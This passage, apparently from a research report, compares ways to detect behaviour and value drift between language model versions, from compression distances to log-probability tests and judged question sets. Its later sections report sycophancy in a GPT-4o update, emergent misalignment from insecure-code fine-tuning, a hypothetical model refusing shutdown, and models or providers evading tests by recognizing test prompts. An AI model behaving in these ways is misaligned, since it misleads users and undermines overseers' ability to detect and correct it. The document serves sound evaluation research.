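A change of form can therefore raise or lower a benchmark score without any change in skill. The formatting marks would probably have had a much smaller effect on the NCD, since they add only a few characters to each program. The benchmark score still reflected a real problem, because GPT-4's code would have failed in any software that ran it directly. The critics acknowledge that changed behavior can hurt users as much as lost ability. Scoring the responses both with and without the extra text shows whether the model has lost ability or only changed its behavior.

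In the prime test, the switch from 638 characters to a single word would produce a large compression distance, both with and without byte shuffling. Neither distance would show that accuracy had fallen.

### Stricter reviews from newer versions

A score can reveal drift even on tasks that have no right answer when the evaluator runs the test. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference. The reviews took place in November 2026, after the human reviewers had submitted their first reviews but before the conference made its decisions. Each model received the official review form and the text of a paper, and rated the paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). The main measure was the accept share, the percentage of papers rated 3 or 4.

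Of 183 randomly drawn papers, 62% were on the accept side with Claude Opus 4.6 and 10% with Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. No paper moved from reject to accept in either comparison. When the same version was rerun on the main sample of 24 papers, between one and five papers switched between accept and reject.

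Detecting such a one-sided change doesn't require a large benchmark. Of the 22 papers in the main sample with usable reviews from both Opus versions, 15 moved to the reject side and none moved the other way. By McNemar's test, chance would produce a result this lopsided about once in 16,000 tries.

Guo then tested whether the prompt was responsible. The original instructions told the models not to inflate or deflate their scores. The table shows the accept shares on the main sample after three changes. The gap covers only papers with reviews from both versions, so it can differ slightly from the difference between the two columns.

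| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Opus 5.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% | 12% | 68 |
| No warning about inflated or deflated scores | 95% | 21% | 74 |
| Acceptance rate of about 30% stated instead | 92% | 12% | 79 |
| One-line system prompt | 57% | 12% | 43 |

Changing the prompt moved Opus 4.6's results by up to 25 points, but none of the changes closed the gap. Even when the prompt included the acceptance rate, Opus 4.6 put almost all papers on the accept side.

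The two versions agreed much better on which papers were stronger. Guo also asked each model to place every paper in a percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the two Opus versions had a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for repeated runs of a single version. The accept shares on those papers differed by 44 percentage points. Switching versions would have moderately changed a ranking of the papers, but it would have greatly changed the decisions of someone who rejected every paper rated below 3. The size of the measured drift therefore depends on how the evaluator summarizes the responses.

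Guo tested whether only the ratings had become stricter by removing the scores from the written reviews and having both versions rate papers from the remaining text. Using the newer version's critiques instead of the older one's lowered the accept share by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. For Opus, 24 of those points remained after another model rewrote the critiques without evaluative language. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6.

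The reviews had therefore changed in content as well as in tone and final rating. The NCD between the two versions' reviews would probably be large, because the newer ones raise many points that the older ones lack. But it would not show that the newer version was stricter, since a version that added 15 compliments per paper might produce a similar distance. Neither method can show yet which version judges better. That requires comparing the ratings with the conference's decisions, due on December 16, 2026.

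### How a flattering update passed its tests

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-known case of a model that passed standard evaluations even though it had changed for the worse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

OpenAI had run its usual offline evaluations of math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It had also run the safety evaluations that could block a release, which mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A sycophantic model can pass all of these because it can still solve equations and refuse malicious requests.

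The trial with a small number of users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people often like to hear that they are right. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore measured something close to what the training had encouraged, so a good result was not independent evidence that the new version was better.

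OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. These should catch a similar update, but the next problem may be one that nobody has written a test for.

A compression distance would probably have detected a change in the new version of GPT-4o, since its flattery should have introduced recurring phrases. But it would probably also have detected a change after each of OpenAI's earlier updates to the model, all of which involved new training, so a significant result would not have distinguished the harmful update from the harmless ones. It also would not have shown what had changed. OpenAI already had a similar warning from its expert testers, but released the update because its measurable results were good.

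### Using a distance to decide where to look

A benchmark shows what has changed and whether it matters, but only on the subjects that someone chose to test. A compression distance works with any prompt, including requests for advice that have no correct answer, although it shows only that the text has changed. An evaluator can use the distance to find prompts on which the versions differ, then read those responses or write scored questions about them. In the GPT-4o case, if the prompts had included messages from users describing their own plans or grievances, the distance might have led someone to read the responses.

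Wide coverage also reduces sensitivity. Suppose an update changes only the advice a model gives to tenants, and 10 of the evaluator's 500 prompts concern tenants. If the drift statistic E rises by 0.20 on those 10 and stays at zero on the rest, its average over all prompts is 0.004, which noise could easily hide. Testing each topic separately avoids this dilution. With 50 topics, however, each test has to use a significance level of 0.1% to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, so it needs more responses to detect the same change. A single benchmark on tenancy law would need no such correction, but someone would first have to suspect that the model's advice in that area had changed.

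An evaluator who runs a benchmark can also compute distances between the responses if these are longer than a few words. This requires no further queries if the evaluator already runs each question several times. If the score falls sharply but the distances stay small, the scoring rule may be penalizing a minor format change, as it did with GPT-4's code, or the versions may be giving different final answers in similar words. If the distances are large but the score is stable, the new version may only be phrasing its answers differently, or it may have changed in a way that the benchmark does not score.

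Researchers could first try this combination on the data from Chen and colleagues, who published their prompts and both versions' responses. They could compute the NCD between the two releases of GPT-4 and check whether the distances are largest on the tasks whose scores changed most. Without repeated responses to the same prompts, though, they would have no baseline for how much responses vary within a single version.

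## How does it compare with tests built to notice any change?

Several research groups have built tests that check only whether a model is still the same model, not how its behavior has changed. These tests are the closest alternatives to the normalized compression distance (NCD). Most of them need only the model's responses, and two use the drift statistic E with a different distance in place of the NCD.

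### The same distribution for every prompt

Let P(y|x) be the probability that the old version gives the response y to a prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the new version. The versions count as the same model if P(y|x) = Q(y|x) for every prompt and every response. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this definition into a practical test. Nobody can try every prompt, so the auditor picks a set of prompts, samples responses to them from both versions, and tests whether P and Q are equal on that set.

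Under this definition, even a trivial difference counts. If an update raised the share of responses that give Feynman's birthplace as "New York City" from 0.8% to 0.9%, P and Q would differ, and a test with enough responses would detect it. A more powerful test therefore also flags more changes that no user would care about. Chauvin and colleagues accept this because any systematic change can make research harder to reproduce.

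A passed test covers only the prompts in the set, but this limitation matters less when the weights have changed. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and tested it on continuations of Wikipedia passages. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time. This supports Kaplan's warning that fine-tuning can alter behavior on unrelated tasks. However, a safety filter that a provider adds for one topic may not affect responses on other topics.

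### A string kernel in place of a compressor

Gao and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), but they measure similarity without embeddings, by counting the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

Here yᵢ is the token at position i, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Padding fills up the shorter response. If responses can have at most L tokens, then d = 1 − k/L is the share of positions that differ, known as the Hamming distance. Putting this distance into the drift statistic gives

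E = 2d(P,Q) − d(P,P) − d(Q,Q) = [k(P,P) + k(Q,Q) − 2k(P,Q)] / L

where each term is an average over pairs. The expression in square brackets is MMD². Model equality testing is therefore the drift test described earlier with the Hamming distance instead of the NCD, and a program for one can run the other after a change to a single function.

Unlike the NCD, the Hamming distance depends on exact alignment. "You should ask for the money in writing" and "First, you should ask for the money in writing" have no word in the same position, so their Hamming distance is at its maximum, even though a compressor can encode nearly all of the second sentence as a repeat of the first. The Hamming version also ignores how words combine. Suppose the old model outputs "Rent, since prices are falling" half the time and "Buy, since prices are rising" the other half, and the new model swaps the reasons. Each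 word is as common in its position as before, so MMD² is zero. The NCD can miss similar changes, as the example with four paragraphs showed.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave five Llama and Mistral models the beginnings of 25 Wikipedia passages and collected continuations of up to 50 tokens. They compared each original model with copies stored at lower precision and with copies watermarked to favor certain tokens so that their text could be recognized later. With an average of ten responses per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Power was much lower for copies stored at 16-bit precision, which differ very little from the 32-bit originals.

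The all-substrings kernel, another similarity they tried, is a better guide to how well a compressor might do, because dictionary compressors also exploit shared strings. For every possible string, the kernel multiplies the number of times it occurs in one response by the number of times it occurs in the other, then adds up the products. This kernel still performed well as responses got longer, but the Hamming kernel had the highest power with few samples. If the NCD behaves like the all-substrings kernel, it needs more responses than the Hamming distance to detect the same change.

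Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. Each endpoint was a particular Llama model served by a particular company, and eleven gave responses detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Across pairs of endpoints and reference models, the distance (MMD²) accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed. Some pairs were far apart despite nearly equal scores, often because both models failed, but in different ways. In one such pair, the first model wrote incorrect code and the second wrote nonsense ending in a string of exclamation marks.

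### Measuring features of the text

*You've Changed* reduces each text to a few numbers, such as its word count, its share of positive words or the variety of its vocabulary. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the distribution of each feature in the two samples. A significant result gives some idea of what changed, for example that the new version writes longer or more cheerful texts. Neither an NCD nor an MMD can provide this information.

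The researchers had five OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. Word count, sentiment and the share of long words separated the models well. A readability score and a measure of how authentic the writing seems did worse and failed to separate some pairs.

One feature, a text's perplexity under the early language model GPT-2, is closely related to compression. Perplexity measures how poorly GPT-2 predicts the text, and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits per token needed to encode the text with GPT-2. Comparing perplexities therefore amounts to using the bits-per-byte monitor described earlier, with GPT-2 as the fixed compressor instead of a dictionary built from old responses. The texts by text-davinci-003 had a perplexity of 7.46, or 2.90 bits per token. Those by gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI named as its replacement, had a perplexity of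 5.83, or 2.54 bits per token.

This is one of the few published comparisons of code lengths between a model and its successor, and the difference was easy to detect. The largest gap between the two distributions was 36.5 percentage points, which would be significant with only about 30 texts from each model. Null tests compared two halves of each model's output, and all five p-values were at least 0.23.

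A partial change was much harder to detect. When the researchers replaced 1% of the old model's 22,000 texts with texts by the new one, the gap was 0.3 points and the test missed it. The test did detect mixtures that differed by 4 or 5 percentage points. The gap shrinks in proportion to the share of texts that change, so halving that share quadruples the number of texts needed. Detecting the 1% mixture would take roughly 280,000 texts from each side.

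### One token instead of a whole response

The most sensitive tests use very little of a model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by Chauvin and colleagues, describes a monitor that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in return, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These numbers vary slightly between requests even if the model is unchanged, so the monitor repeats the request and averages the log probability of each candidate token. It then computes the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages and uses a permutation test to get a p-value.

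To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues created TinyChange, a collection of 58 altered copies of each of five small models. They fine-tuned some copies for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. In others, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise. They scored each test by its AUC, the probability that its statistic is larger for an altered copy than for an unaltered one. A test that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

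| Test | AUC over all copies | Smallest share of deleted weights detected reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less |
| 100 algebra questions from a benchmark | 0.878 | 6% |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 50% |

"Reliably" here means with an AUC of at least 0.9. Model equality testing did far worse than in Gao and colleagues' own simulations, mainly because many of these changes are tiny. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step changed a model's weights about 1/3,000 as much as one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

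Log-probability tracking works only if the provider returns log probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints on the OpenRouter gateway did. It can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten responses at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. A compressor that processes whole responses would easily detect the shorter responses.

Chauvin and colleagues' *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* achieves similar sensitivity from text alone. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely first token. If a small change in the weights raises one token's score by 0.01, its probability rises from 50% to only 50.2% at temperature 1, but to more than 99.99% at temperature 0.001. The first token of the response, which used to vary between the two, is now almost always the same. For a prompt with a clear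 favorite, the same change has no visible effect at low temperature.

Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and small fluctuations in the hardware make them fairly common. To find them, the method sends short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any that produce different first tokens as border inputs. After 2,000 prompts, it found at least one border input on 76% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method then records 50 responses to each of five border inputs and later compares them with three new responses to each.

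This test had an AUC of 0.9 on an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Model equality testing came close only when it used about thirty times the budget. The researchers also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One of these is confirmed in the changelog of the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

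Border inputs are specific to a model, so an auditor has to find them before the update and may need new ones after it. Some providers hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, including the first token. Even a successful detection doesn't show whether behavior that matters to users has changed, since it may mean only that the model now always continues a random fragment with the same word.

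### Monitoring without a new search after every change

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does not tailor prompts to each model. It makes 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and turns the first token of each response into an embedding. It then computes E from straight-line distances between these embeddings, sums the results over all prompts, and runs a permutation test.

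The monitor repeats this every few hours, which would normally produce many false alarms. To prevent them, it converts the p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 if nothing has changed. In that case, the probability of an e-value of 1,000 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. By combining e-values, the monitor can check the accumulated evidence after every round and stop whenever it is strong enough, without raising the false-alarm rate. A daily NCD test could use the same technique, because it also produces p-values.

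Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they hosted themselves. The monitor detected four of these on the next round: a different model family, a newer version, 8-bit quantization and different serving software. It took 18 rounds to detect the fifth, a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They report no false alarms in these experiments.

### When the model supplies the code lengths

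The ideal code length of a text depends on its probability. A drift monitor built on zstandard or PPMd has to estimate that probability from a sample of the old version's responses. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so an evaluator with access to both versions can calculate the exact code lengths that a compressor only approximates.

Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector*, did this for 1,018 models and 10,000 fixed pieces of text, with an average length of 972 bytes. They described each model by the list of its log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the texts. If ℓᵢ(x) is model i's log-likelihood for text x, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two models is approximately

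KL(pᵢ, pⱼ) ≈ ½ Var[ℓᵢ(x) − ℓⱼ(x)]

The formula uses the variance because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, so drift that makes some texts less likely must make others more likely. Suppose the log-likelihood rises by 10 for half the texts and falls by 10 for the other half. The variance is then 100 and the divergence is 50 nats, or about 0.07 bits per byte.

The method gives plausible distances between closely related models. Llama 3 8B was 0.000 bits per byte from what appears to be a re-upload of the same weights, and 0.01 to 0.33 from its nearest fine-tuned relatives. DeepSeek's 7B base model was 0.36 from the chat model built on it. Oyama and colleagues also used models' log-likelihoods to predict their average benchmark scores, and the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.976. They caution that near-copies of the same model in the training and test data may have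 made the prediction easier.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* uses KL divergence to compare differences due to quantization, random seeds and stages of training on the same scale. It found that a model's behavior stabilizes early in training while its weights keep changing, so a large change in the weights doesn't necessarily mean a large change in behavior.

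For drift in a chat model, the probabilities of responses to particular prompts are more relevant than those of stand-alone texts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Takase, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2026) therefore uses log p(y|x) for 10,000 fixed pairs of prompt x and response y. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompts shifted 552 models in a consistent direction, as did repeating each prompt. Making both changes produced roughly the sum of the two shifts. Edits to a system prompt might cause similarly regular shifts.

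These methods need no generated responses, which removes the sampling noise that makes a within-version baseline necessary. The evaluator can also choose texts on the subject of concern, but the approximation becomes less accurate if the models predict those texts poorly, and it may miss changes that the texts don't cover. The main obstacle is that computing log p(y|x) for a response the model didn't generate requires the weights or an API that scores supplied text. The log probabilities in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring cover only the most likely tokens in the model's own response.

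An evaluator who has the original weights can also check whether a provider is serving them faithfully. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* compares a hosted model with a trusted local copy and reports higher power than earlier tests when the number of queries is limited. This method does not work for closed models, because only the provider has the weights.

### Alarms caused by the servers

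All these tests can react to changes in serving software and hardware that are unrelated to a model update. In Leshin and colleagues' experiments, the monitor raised an alarm when the same model moved from one serving program, vLLM, to another, Transformers. In December 2025, it flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Log-probability tracking flagged an endpoint where only the text of the tokens had changed, not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial tokenizer change.

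These alarms are statistically correct, because P and Q do differ, but they are false alarms for someone who wants to know whether the model still gives the same advice. They can also be constant. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitoring flagged a change in nearly every round for the model Kimi K2 as served by DeepInfra, but none for the same model served by its developer, Moonshot. An alarm about DeepInfra's endpoint would therefore have been almost useless as evidence of an update.

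Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by using two references, Meta's weights at full precision and at 16-bit precision. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This rule keeps harmless 16-bit copies from causing alarms, but somewhat reduces the test's power. For a closed model, null tests on samples from different days serve a similar purpose. In their live monitoring of border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the new pattern lasted at least four days. This filters out brief faults, but not a permanent move to new hardware.

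A test that uses only text may miss a switch to a cheaper, lower-precision copy of the model, as the low power against 16-bit copies shows. It may still flag new serving software. A provider that wants to hide a change may also be able to evade such tests, for instance by recognizing the test prompts and answering them with the old model.

### What is left for a compressor

A specialized test, if one is available, is a better choice than a compressor for finding out only whether a model has changed at all. Tests that use log probabilities or border inputs can detect a single step of fine-tuning from a few tokens. Nobody seems to have run the NCD on TinyChange, but it would have to do far better than the Hamming distance to compete with these tests.

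It could also be tested on the million responses that Gao and colleagues published, which include quantized and watermarked copies of five models. Computing E with PPMd on the same samples would give a statistical power directly comparable to their 77.4%. But the compressor would be at a disadvantage because a 50-token continuation has only about 200 characters.

Compression is more useful when the specialized tests can't run. An evaluator who saved ordinary responses before an update, but no log probabilities or border inputs, can still compute the NCD after the provider has withdrawn the old version. The Hamming distance and embeddings also work on saved responses. But the Hamming distance compares words by position, so a new opening phrase can misalign every later word, which the NCD avoids. Unlike an embedding, the NCD needs no neural network, though it is probably less sensitive to meaning.

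The choice of prompts also matters. If a provider adds a filter that affects only questions about tenancy, a monitor that sends "x" every hour will probably never detect it. Any test on full responses to tenants' questions, including one that uses the NCD, could detect it.

After an announced update, evaluators already know that P and Q differ, so it is more useful to find out where. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their inexpensive test to trigger a more thorough investigation. An evaluator could then compute E for each prompt from full responses to help decide which responses to read first, as they can alongside a benchmark.

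## Can it reveal a change in values?

A compressor can detect a change in values only through the wording of the responses. Whether it does depends on how much the wording changes and in how many responses. A difference between two versions' responses does not show that their values differ.

### The case for yes

Models often express values in stock phrases. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, as do hedges such as "it depends on your situation". If an update makes a model refuse or hedge more often, these phrases occur in more of its responses, and compressors are good at finding repeated phrases. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 went from answering almost all questions in Chen and colleagues' opinion survey to declining most of them.

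*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) found a similar pattern in 30 models tested for social bias with more than a million prompts. Training models to follow instructions mainly made them abstain from answering, and changed their internal representations little. Google's Gemma models favored refusal, while Llama 3.1 came close to neutral and refused less often. A compressor should detect differences like these.

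Another advantage is that a compressor needs no list of values, so nobody has to guess which one will change. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) mentions an earlier analysis of 700,000 conversations that identified more than 3,000 distinct values in Claude's responses, too many for any evaluator to write questions about them all. For the newer study, Anthropic condensed the values into four axes, one of which might run from emotional warmth to rigor, and compared models along them in 300,000 conversations. A shift that none of the axes captures would not appear in the results.

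### A reversed answer and a new greeting

Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it would let its operator shut it down. The old version begins "I would accept that decision" and the new one begins "I would not accept that decision", and the rest of the text keeps the same style. A dictionary compressor encodes the difference by storing the word "not" and starting a new pointer after it, which takes perhaps 6 bytes. If the new version instead opened with "Great question! I'm happy to think this through with you", encoding that opening might take 30 bytes.

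The effect on the drift statistic E follows from the earlier example, in which two responses from one version share 100 bytes of compressed content and have 300 bytes each of their own. If every new response also contains the same g extra bytes, the three average distances are

d(P,P) = 300/400

d(Q,Q) = 300/(400 + g)

d(P,Q) = (300 + g)/(400 + g)

and E works out to 1.25g/(400 + g). That is 0.018 for the reversal and 0.087 for the greeting. An update that reverses the model's position on being shut down would have about a fifth of the effect of one that makes it more polite. If an update did both, E would be 0.103, and almost all of it would come from the greeting.

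Hurwitz and colleagues note that compression distances correspond to ordinary distances between lists of features, and that how the compressor works determines what those features are. For gzip, the features are strings, each weighted roughly by the number of bytes it takes up, so a word that reverses the meaning of a response gets no extra weight. Replacing the compressor with an encoder would not reliably solve this, because embeddings also handle negation poorly.

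A real shift would rarely change only one word, because a model that objects to a shutdown will probably also give different reasons. The new reasons could add hundreds of bytes, making the shift much easier to detect. But reasons can also change while the verdict stays the same. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models' verdicts on moral scenarios with and without step-by-step reasoning. Turning reasoning on reversed 9% of verdicts for Qwen3.5-397B, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Claude and Gemini. All five models changed the ethical framework they named as their rationale more often than they changed the verdict. GPT-5.5 changed it in 11% of scenarios. A large distance between two sets of moral advice could therefore mean that the model now gives different reasons for the same advice.

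### When only a few responses change

A harmful change may also be rare. Suppose the new version Q responds just as the old version P did with probability 1 − e, and otherwise gives a new kind of response from a distribution R. The average distances are then

d(P,Q) = (1 − e) · d(P,P) + e · d(P,R)

d(Q,Q) = (1 − e)² · d(P,P) + 2e(1 − e) · d(P,R) + e² · d(R,R)

Putting these into E = 2d(P,Q) − d(P,P) − d(Q,Q) cancels every term that is proportional to e, and leaves

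E(P,Q) = e² · [2d(P,R) − d(P,P) − d(R,R)] = e² · E(P,R)

If only a fraction e of the responses have changed, the statistic is e² times what it would be if every response had changed. This is because the changed responses raise both the distance between the versions and the new version's own baseline, so subtracting the baseline removes most of the effect.

The noise in E also shrinks. With n responses from each version, the error in an average usually falls in proportion to 1/√n. But when the versions are nearly the same, the errors in the three averages largely cancel, so the noise in E falls in proportion to 1/n. An effect of size e² therefore exceeds the noise once n is on the order of 1/e².

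A reliable judge, human or machine, that looks for a behavior the old version never showed has an easier task, because a single case is enough to reveal a change. If the new version shows the behavior in a fraction e of its responses, the probability of seeing no case in n responses is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/e.

| Share of responses that change | E, relative to a complete change | Responses needed for E (order of magnitude) | Responses needed for a judge |
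|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 30 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |

Suppose that 1% of responses change to a new kind, and that the average distance is 0.65 between responses of the same kind and 0.85 between an old and a new kind. A complete change would give an E of 0.40, so the 1% change gives 0.01² × 0.40 = 0.00004. If individual distances vary at random by about 0.05, the test needs roughly 10,000 responses from each version to a single prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using 100 prompts that all change in the same way lowers the number to about 1,000 per prompt, but raises the total to 100,000. The judge needs 300 responses in total, from any mixture of these prompts.

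The square comes from the statistic, not the compressor, so E has the same problem with embeddings or the Hamming distance. The judge's advantage also depends on assumptions, such as how often it wrongly flags harmless responses. If it flags 1% of them, a real change of 1% raises the flagged share from 1% to about 2%, and detecting this increase takes about 2,300 responses from each version. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing misalignment rates of 0.4% and 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

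An evaluator might avoid much of the dilution by using the compressor to sort responses instead of averaging them. The evaluator would compute the conditional code length of each new response given a pool of old responses to the same prompt, divide it by the response's length, and read the responses with the highest values. Among 300 new responses, about three would be of the new kind. They would probably rank near the top if they contained unfamiliar phrases, but an added "not" would not be enough to put them there.

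### Measuring shifts with judged questions

In October 2026, Kaplan used value shifts of known strength to measure how small a shift can be detected with a judged question set. The two main sets covered self-interest (whether a model seeks more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs) and oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified). Each had 30 questions in six wordings. A third set had 35 harmful requests. Another language model labeled the replies, and its labels matched reviewers' labels for 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

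To create the shifts, Kaplan fine-tuned copies of two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. Each copy got the same questions and amount of training, but a different share of the answers was subtly harmful. Kaplan compared these copies with one trained only on correct answers. Even training on correct answers lowered the Llama model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

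In null tests on 40 configurations, the 95% confidence interval for self-interest excluded zero in two, the number expected by chance. To be detected 80% of the time with 30 questions, a shift had to be at least about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. The models' own randomness caused most of the noise and the judge caused 2% to 16% of it, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better judge.

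The choice of questions also mattered more than the judge in another way. In a preliminary run, training Qwen only on harmful answers lowered the share of aligned replies (those in line with what the developer and users want) by 2.6 points across seven dimensions. The interval ran from −8.2 to +2.4, so the overall score showed no clear shift. But the share fell by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 points for oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. Kaplan wrote new questions for these two dimensions before running the main experiments.

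The main experiments gave these changes in the share of aligned replies on self-interest, in percentage points:

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of its training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights had already shifted by 30 points when 75% were harmful. In a separate run of the 75% copy, only 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the shift, lowering the measured value from 21 points to 5.

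The reasoning did not reveal the change either. It was aligned about as often as the answers, and fewer than 2% of replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that training on plain answers may have mainly changed how the model answers directly, and that reasoning may also let its original safety training take effect again.

Training Llama on risky financial advice produced a shift of 41 points, so the effect is not specific to medicine. But both models are small, most doses had only one training run, and none of the changes came from a provider's update. The questions were also recognizable as test questions. Two judge models rated them 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test.

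### Changes that the outputs do not show

A compressor, an embedding and a judge all work on the same replies. In Kaplan's results with reasoning on, the 75% copy was within 3 points of the copy trained on correct advice, so its self-interest replies contained little or no value shift to detect. A compressor might still have found a difference in wording, but that difference would not have been evidence about the model's values.

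Direct measurements of the model's internal activity did show the change. On a scale where the fully harmful copy is at 100%, the power-seeking reading reached 71% in the 75% copy. But like compression distances, these readings also respond to many other kinds of change. Fine-tuning on correct advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading by about twice as much as the harmful content added to that shift. Kaplan could separate the two effects only by comparing copies with matched training. Customers can't do this when a provider updates its model, because they have no harmless copy of the update to compare it with.

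Conditions other than reasoning can also hide a shift. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports experiments that trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless examples. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared aligned in standard evaluations whatever the mixture. But when a system prompt about coding preceded the questions, it gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as the share of insecure code increased. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed a similar pattern.

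An evaluator should therefore sample responses with reasoning on and off, and with system prompts like those in real use, and calculate E separately for each setting. Even then, a model that recognizes a test and behaves differently during it can defeat any method that uses only its responses.

### Emergent misalignment

The training on insecure code comes from the best-known example of fine-tuning that accidentally changes a model's values. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. The new model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. When asked questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

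"Emergent Misalignment" tested a model fine-tuned on insecure code with eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm and filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. The rate was about 50% with GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. The effect did not appear in copies trained on secure code, or in copies trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching.

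*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 23.1 points on a test of deception. But misalignment was uncommon in the open models that the researchers trained in the same way. Other training data can affect open models more. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0% to 40.7%.

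Whether E would detect such a change depends heavily on the rate. At 20%, E has 4% of its full value, so 1/e² is 25 and the test could succeed with a modest number of responses. But Kaplan cites a study by Dickson in which training nine open models on insecure code raised the share of misaligned responses from 0.07% to 0.68%. For that increase, 1/e² is about 27,000, while a judge could distinguish the two rates with about 1,600 independent responses from each version.

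Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is also uneven across questions. This could help a test that examines each prompt separately, because the misalignment rate on some prompts is much higher than the average. But Kaplan counts even thousands of replies to the eight questions as only eight independent observations.

A compression distance could be very misleading about a change in values. In one of the control experiments, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model, which had no training as an assistant, on secure code and another on insecure code. Both copies then answered every question with code, even the questions about ruling the world, so the NCD between the original's responses and those of either copy would probably be very large. Betley and colleagues had to place the questions inside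 a web application, where code is a natural answer, before a judge could establish that the insecure copy often gave misaligned answers and the secure copy did not.

### Moral answers across releases

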